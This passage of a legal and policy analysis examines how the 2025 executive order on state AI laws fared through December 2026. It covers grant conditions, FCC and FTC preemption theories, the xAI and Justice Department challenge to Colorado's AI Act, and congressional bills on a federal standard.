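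Bullock adds that a judge would have to decide that a law's safety benefits were too small to justify its burdens, a decision courts usually leave to legislatures. The Supreme Court distinguished *Pike* itself, a case about packing Arizona cantaloupes, from safety regulation. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, in the conservative Daily Signal, also raises doubts. It points out that the state laws apply equally to local and out-of-state companies, so they fall outside the doctrine's core ban on discrimination.

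Supporters of federal authority have proposed broader theories. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI involves interstate commerce and speech much more than older products did. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) finds a general principle against state obstruction in more than a century of Supreme Court decisions. But Frazier says this principle has "operated without a name", so a judge would have to accept a new reading of those cases.

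The administration's best targets are laws that apply to developers of downloadable models who do no business in the state. A rule that makes a local employer audit its hiring software would be a poor target because the state is regulating conduct within its borders. Even a win might not help much with other states' laws, because lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, as Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom noted in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026).

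The order also mentions state laws that conflict with existing federal regulations. Few federal regulations deal with AI, so Bullock expected "slim pickings" for the task force.

### Conditions on federal grants

Congress can attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Such conditions must promote the general welfare, be clear, relate to the purpose of the funding, and not require states to violate the Constitution.

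The conditions also must not amount to coercion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, often more than a tenth of the state's budget, if the state refused to expand the program. Congress had written the conditions in both cases, whereas under the executive order officials would add conditions that Congress never voted on.

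The administration's strongest argument on BEAD is that Congress made decisions under the program very hard to challenge. The BEAD statute exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. In suits brought under the BEAD statute, judges must uphold a decision unless it resulted from corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. Commerce can also argue that it is setting terms for money it has not yet released, because it withdrew approval for all non-deployment spending in June 2025.

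States would argue that Congress set a formula for dividing the money and never authorized Commerce to withhold it over unrelated laws. The order directs Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. Bullock finds this connection implausible, since transparency rules for AI companies would hardly affect a provider building a network. In a similar dispute in November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not require grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. The judge found that the requirement exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

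That ruling supports the states, but the BEAD statute's limits on lawsuits did not apply in that case. States might avoid those limits by claiming that Commerce acted entirely outside its authority, though courts accept such claims only in narrow circumstances.

Bullock also thinks the states could plausibly claim coercion, but this looks like one of their weaker arguments. Divided equally, $21 billion would come to about $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories, paid once. For most states, that is far less than the Medicaid money at stake in *NFIB*. The states have a better case that Congress did not authorize the condition and that it has little to do with broadband.

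The threat could work even without a federal victory in court, because a lawsuit might hold up a state's money for years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025), California legislators dropped a plan to cap broadband prices for low-income households after learning that companies in the BEAD program would have to be exempt. Smaller, rural states, many of which have Republican governments, would find it harder to give up the money than California or New York. Republican senators from West Virginia and Mississippi had already asked for states to keep their non-deployment funds.

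The other discretionary grants are worth far more. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, more than a quarter of which is discretionary, by Bullock's account. Whether an agency can add an AI condition depends on the statute behind each grant, because some statutes leave the choice of recipients almost entirely to the agency and others give it little freedom. A condition on a grant for AI research would be easier to defend than the same condition on a grant for road repairs.

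### The FCC and the FTC

The FCC's power to preempt state AI laws would have to come from the Communications Act, which covers communications by wire and radio. Companies that develop AI models generally do not provide telephone or broadcast service. The commission's best argument would rest on its power under the act to override state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications service. It might use that power against a state law that stopped a phone company from using AI to run its network, but a national disclosure standard for AI models would go far beyond that.

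Even some supporters of preemption think the FCC would lose. Bullock quotes one, Lawrence Spiwak, who studied the commission's powers and called the attempt a "Quixotic exercise in futility". In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it has no authority to regulate. The Supreme Court has since told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and to demand clear permission from Congress when an agency claims a major new power. Section 6 only requires the FCC to consider a standard, so the commission could comply with the order and still conclude it has no authority to adopt one.

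The FTC has power over AI companies because the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in most industries. Section 7 of the order requires the FTC to explain when that ban preempts state laws requiring changes to "truthful outputs". Suppose a company sells software that predicts which borrowers will repay a loan, and the predictions are less favorable on average for one ethnic group. The administration argues that a state anti-discrimination law could force the company to change accurate scores. On this argument, the company would then be selling false results, which federal law forbids, so it could not obey both laws.

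Colorado's law, the order's main example, does not fit this argument well. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "unlawful" discrimination, and Bullock found nothing in it that dictated a false output. A company that adjusted its scores could also avoid deceiving customers by telling them how it had done so. Bullock knew of no case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

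A policy statement would not settle the preemption question, because it only sets out the agency's view of the law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court declined to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's published opinion that its drug-labeling rules preempted state lawsuits. A company could cite the FTC's statement in court, but judges would give it only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. The FTC would have a stronger claim to preemption if it wrote a binding rule, but issuing one requires public hearings and evidence that the deceptive practice is widespread.

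## What the executive order had produced by December 2026

A year after Trump signed the order, no court had ruled for the federal government against a state AI law, and Congress had not passed a law to preempt one. The agencies had missed most of their deadlines.

| Task | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; the Justice Department has joined one suit against a state AI law |
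| Commerce evaluation of state laws | March 11 | No known publication |
| Notice tying BEAD money to AI laws | March 11 | No known AI condition |
| AI conditions on other grants | None | No state publicly known to have lost a grant |
| FCC proceeding on AI disclosure | 90 days after the evaluation | No sign that it has begun |
| FTC policy statement | March 11 | Proposed July 1, not final |
| Recommendations for a preemption law | None | Published March 20 |

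### The Colorado case

Colorado's 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205), which the order criticized by name, was the first state AI law the Justice Department challenged in court. The act covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or strongly influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and similar matters. It required developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which included unintended harm to a protected group as well as deliberate bias.

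The act also imposed more specific duties, described in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Jenner & Block. Developers had to disclose how they trained a system and what risks of discrimination it carried. Businesses using the system had to run a risk-management program, assess its impact and tell people when it played a part in a decision about them.

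Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law with "reservations" about its effect on innovation. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on April 9, 2026, it quoted his remarks and similar concerns from five other prominent Colorado Democrats, including the defendant, Attorney General Phil Weiser, according to News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*.

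xAI brought six constitutional claims. It argued that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The company objected in particular to an exemption for systems used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24 and relied on equal protection alone. It argued that a duty to prevent unintended disparities forces companies to take race and sex into account when they adjust their systems, and that the diversity exemption permits deliberate discrimination (Justice Department 2026).

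The department did not claim that federal law preempted Colorado's act or that the act burdened interstate commerce, although the order had listed both grounds. Relying on equal protection instead had a practical advantage, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. The judge let the department in on that basis the same day, as the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows. The department also avoided having to get around the Supreme Court's pork ruling.

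A court that accepted the first argument would also cast doubt on federal employment law, which has long held employers liable for unjustified practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. The challenge to the exemption is narrower, and a judge could strike that clause and leave the rest of the act in place.

### The pause and the replacement law

The court never ruled on these arguments. On April 27, a magistrate judge approved a pause that xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had agreed to. Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction, even once that period ends. The order applies to other companies as well as xAI, and it also covers any replacement law that Colorado enacted in the same legislative session.

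Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, and the 2024 act never took effect. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. A business must tell people that it uses automated technology in important decisions. If a decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain it and the technology's role. The person can ask the business to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review the decision.

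The rewrite behind this retreat was already under way when the department intervened in the federal lawsuit, less than three weeks before Polis signed the new law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Polis had released a plan in March to replace bias audits with transparency notices, and that he and the technology industry had wanted changes since 2024. He had also supported the failed moratorium, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, an analysis by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group.

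The lawsuits may still have helped the bill pass. Lawmakers had not introduced a bill by April 28, with two weeks left in the session, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cites xAI's suit as one reason for the change. The Justice Department's influence is harder to isolate, because xAI had already sued and the planned rewrite already dropped much of what the department challenged.

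The case remains open. xAI must request its injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Davis Wright Tremaine gave the deadline as June 11, counting from the signing of the new law, but the docket showed no request by mid-November. EPIC thinks the new law may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, but xAI can amend its complaint to challenge the new law instead.

Weiser's office published draft rules in August and must adopt final ones before January 1, 2027, when the new law takes effect, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If the office finishes in late December, xAI could wait until late January to file, and the law would take effect before Weiser's office, its only enforcer, could enforce it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology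 Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months before companies have to comply. The court's order already gives them some of that time.

### Other lawsuits and a second task force

The Colorado case is the only publicly known one in which the Justice Department has become a party against a state AI law. The department also filed a brief in Minnesota, where xAI is challenging a ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of people from ordinary photographs. The Minnesota law carries penalties of up to $500,000 and holds platforms liable even if they did not know what a user had made.

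In its August 18 brief, the department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, the judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed. He did not decide whether the law was likely to violate the First Amendment (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*), so the ruling gives little guidance on other state laws.

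xAI had also failed to win an early injunction against California's law on disclosing training data, and has appealed that decision too. The department's help in Colorado thus went to a company that was already suing states on its own.

In November 2026, the Justice Department announced another AI task force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported that it would coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serve as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The AI Litigation Task Force exists solely to challenge state laws, whereas the new group's announced work is mostly about people who misuse AI, so its creation is not evidence of more suits against states. The two groups' work could still overlap, since a suit against a state over its AI law is also a civil case involving AI.

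### The missing list of onerous laws

The Commerce Department had almost certainly not published its evaluation of state AI laws by late April 2026. On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) listed the evaluation among three tasks that agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced. Cooper and colleagues wrote five days later that Commerce had yet to release it. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* contradicts both sources, giving a publication date of March 11 and naming Colorado's act and California's SB 53 among the laws that Commerce found onerous.

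The wiki also gets related facts wrong. Its page on the Colorado case, *XAI Corp v Weiser*, dates the lawsuit to 2025 and calls the Justice Department an amicus, an outsider who advises the court, when it is a party. No evaluation had come to light by early December.

The delay has held up the BEAD condition and the FCC's proceeding, which both depend on the list. The FCC is therefore probably not late, and it does not seem to have started early. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), published on November 29, named the order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the year's main attempts to override state AI laws. It did not name an FCC proceeding, which would have belonged among them.

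Leaving the list unpublished helps the administration because states have nothing to challenge in court. It also means that legislators who want to avoid the "onerous" label have to guess what would qualify.

### The broadband money

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, also missed the March deadline for its notice on AI laws. At a House hearing on June 30, its head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance on the unspent money "this summer". Asked about the AI condition, she said that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship" but that there was "no final decision", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Representative Doris Matsui, the California Democrat who had opposed preemption in the defense bill, replied that Congress had never tied broadband money to a state's AI laws.

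On September 3, NTIA announced that some of the $21 billion would go to homes and businesses that still lacked service and had been left out of the previous year's bidding. The next day it said that more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). NTIA is not publicly known to have attached an AI condition to any of these funds.

The delay affects every state with money left over, including those with no AI laws. That weakens the order's incentive, because a state that drops an AI bill does not get its money any sooner. A cautious governor might still prefer to have no disputed law when NTIA decides.

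### The FTC's proposed statement

On July 1, almost four months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Under the proposal, federal regulation would implicitly override state measures such as Colorado's 2024 act where they conflict. The FTC relies on the order's argument that altering accurate results deceives customers.

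The dispute is over whether state and federal law conflict, since no one disputes that valid federal law prevails when they do. EPIC told the FTC that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That objection is sound if the FTC is claiming that its own announcement overrides state laws. But the FTC can reply that the preemption would come from the statute Congress passed, and that it is only explaining the statute's effect. It would then have to show that obeying a particular state law makes a company deceive someone.

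Colorado is a poor example for that purpose. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the proposal specifically mentions the 2024 act. Polis had signed the act's repeal seven weeks earlier. The replacement lets people correct false personal data but does not require a business to correct a system's predictions or scores, so a lender could comply while leaving an accurate score unchanged.

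Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed on November 29.

### From a national standard to a federal floor

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework itself had no legal effect, and two House members did the most to turn the idea into a bill.

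The June 4 draft House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The 2025 moratorium had offered no such federal rules in exchange for restricting state laws.

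They later introduced a more limited bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors and control over their own purchasing.

After Democrats won the House in the November midterm elections, Trahan changed her position. In her November 19 summary of a revised bill, she proposed floor preemption, which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal standard.

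These versions would treat an Illinois law differently. From 2028, the law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The June draft would probably have suspended it for three years. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would keep other states from copying it. Under Trahan's revision, Illinois could keep its audits as long as they were more protective than the federal rules. The introduced bill would not override Colorado's requirement to notify job applicants and borrowers, because that duty falls on businesses that use AI.

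Deciding which law is more protective could be difficult. New York will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. If Congress chose seven days, only New York's deadline would survive. But if a state set a shorter deadline and covered fewer kinds of incidents, someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

A floor would also give the administration much less than the single national standard it wants. Trahan's revision contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), so it might displace very little state law. A Democratic House could pass it, but Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Neither version had become law by early December.

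### What states did in the meantime

States kept passing AI laws after Trump's order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks starting January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois enacted its audit law in July. Connecticut passed new laws on AI and privacy, according to Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch*. Colorado weakened its rules on automated decisions but also passed a chatbot law that covers age estimates and protocols for conversations about suicide.

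Illinois is better evidence than New York that the order did not stop determined states. New York's legislature had passed its bill in June 2025, six months before the order, so only the governor's decision came afterward. Illinois acted knowing about the threat. When Roth testified in June, it was one of two states still waiting for NTIA to approve their main broadband plans, and its governor signed the audit law the next month anyway.

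Despite these examples, the order may still have deterred some legislators. New York, Illinois, Connecticut, Minnesota and Colorado all have Democratic governors, who had little to lose by defying Trump. The order was more likely to work in Republican states, where legislators are politically closer to the White House and rural areas need the broadband money more. If a sponsor there dropped a bill or removed its toughest section because of the order, there may be no public record of it. A count of abandoned bills would not show how many the order stopped, because most state bills fail every year, and industry lobbying, cost and doubts like Polis's would have stopped some of these anyway.
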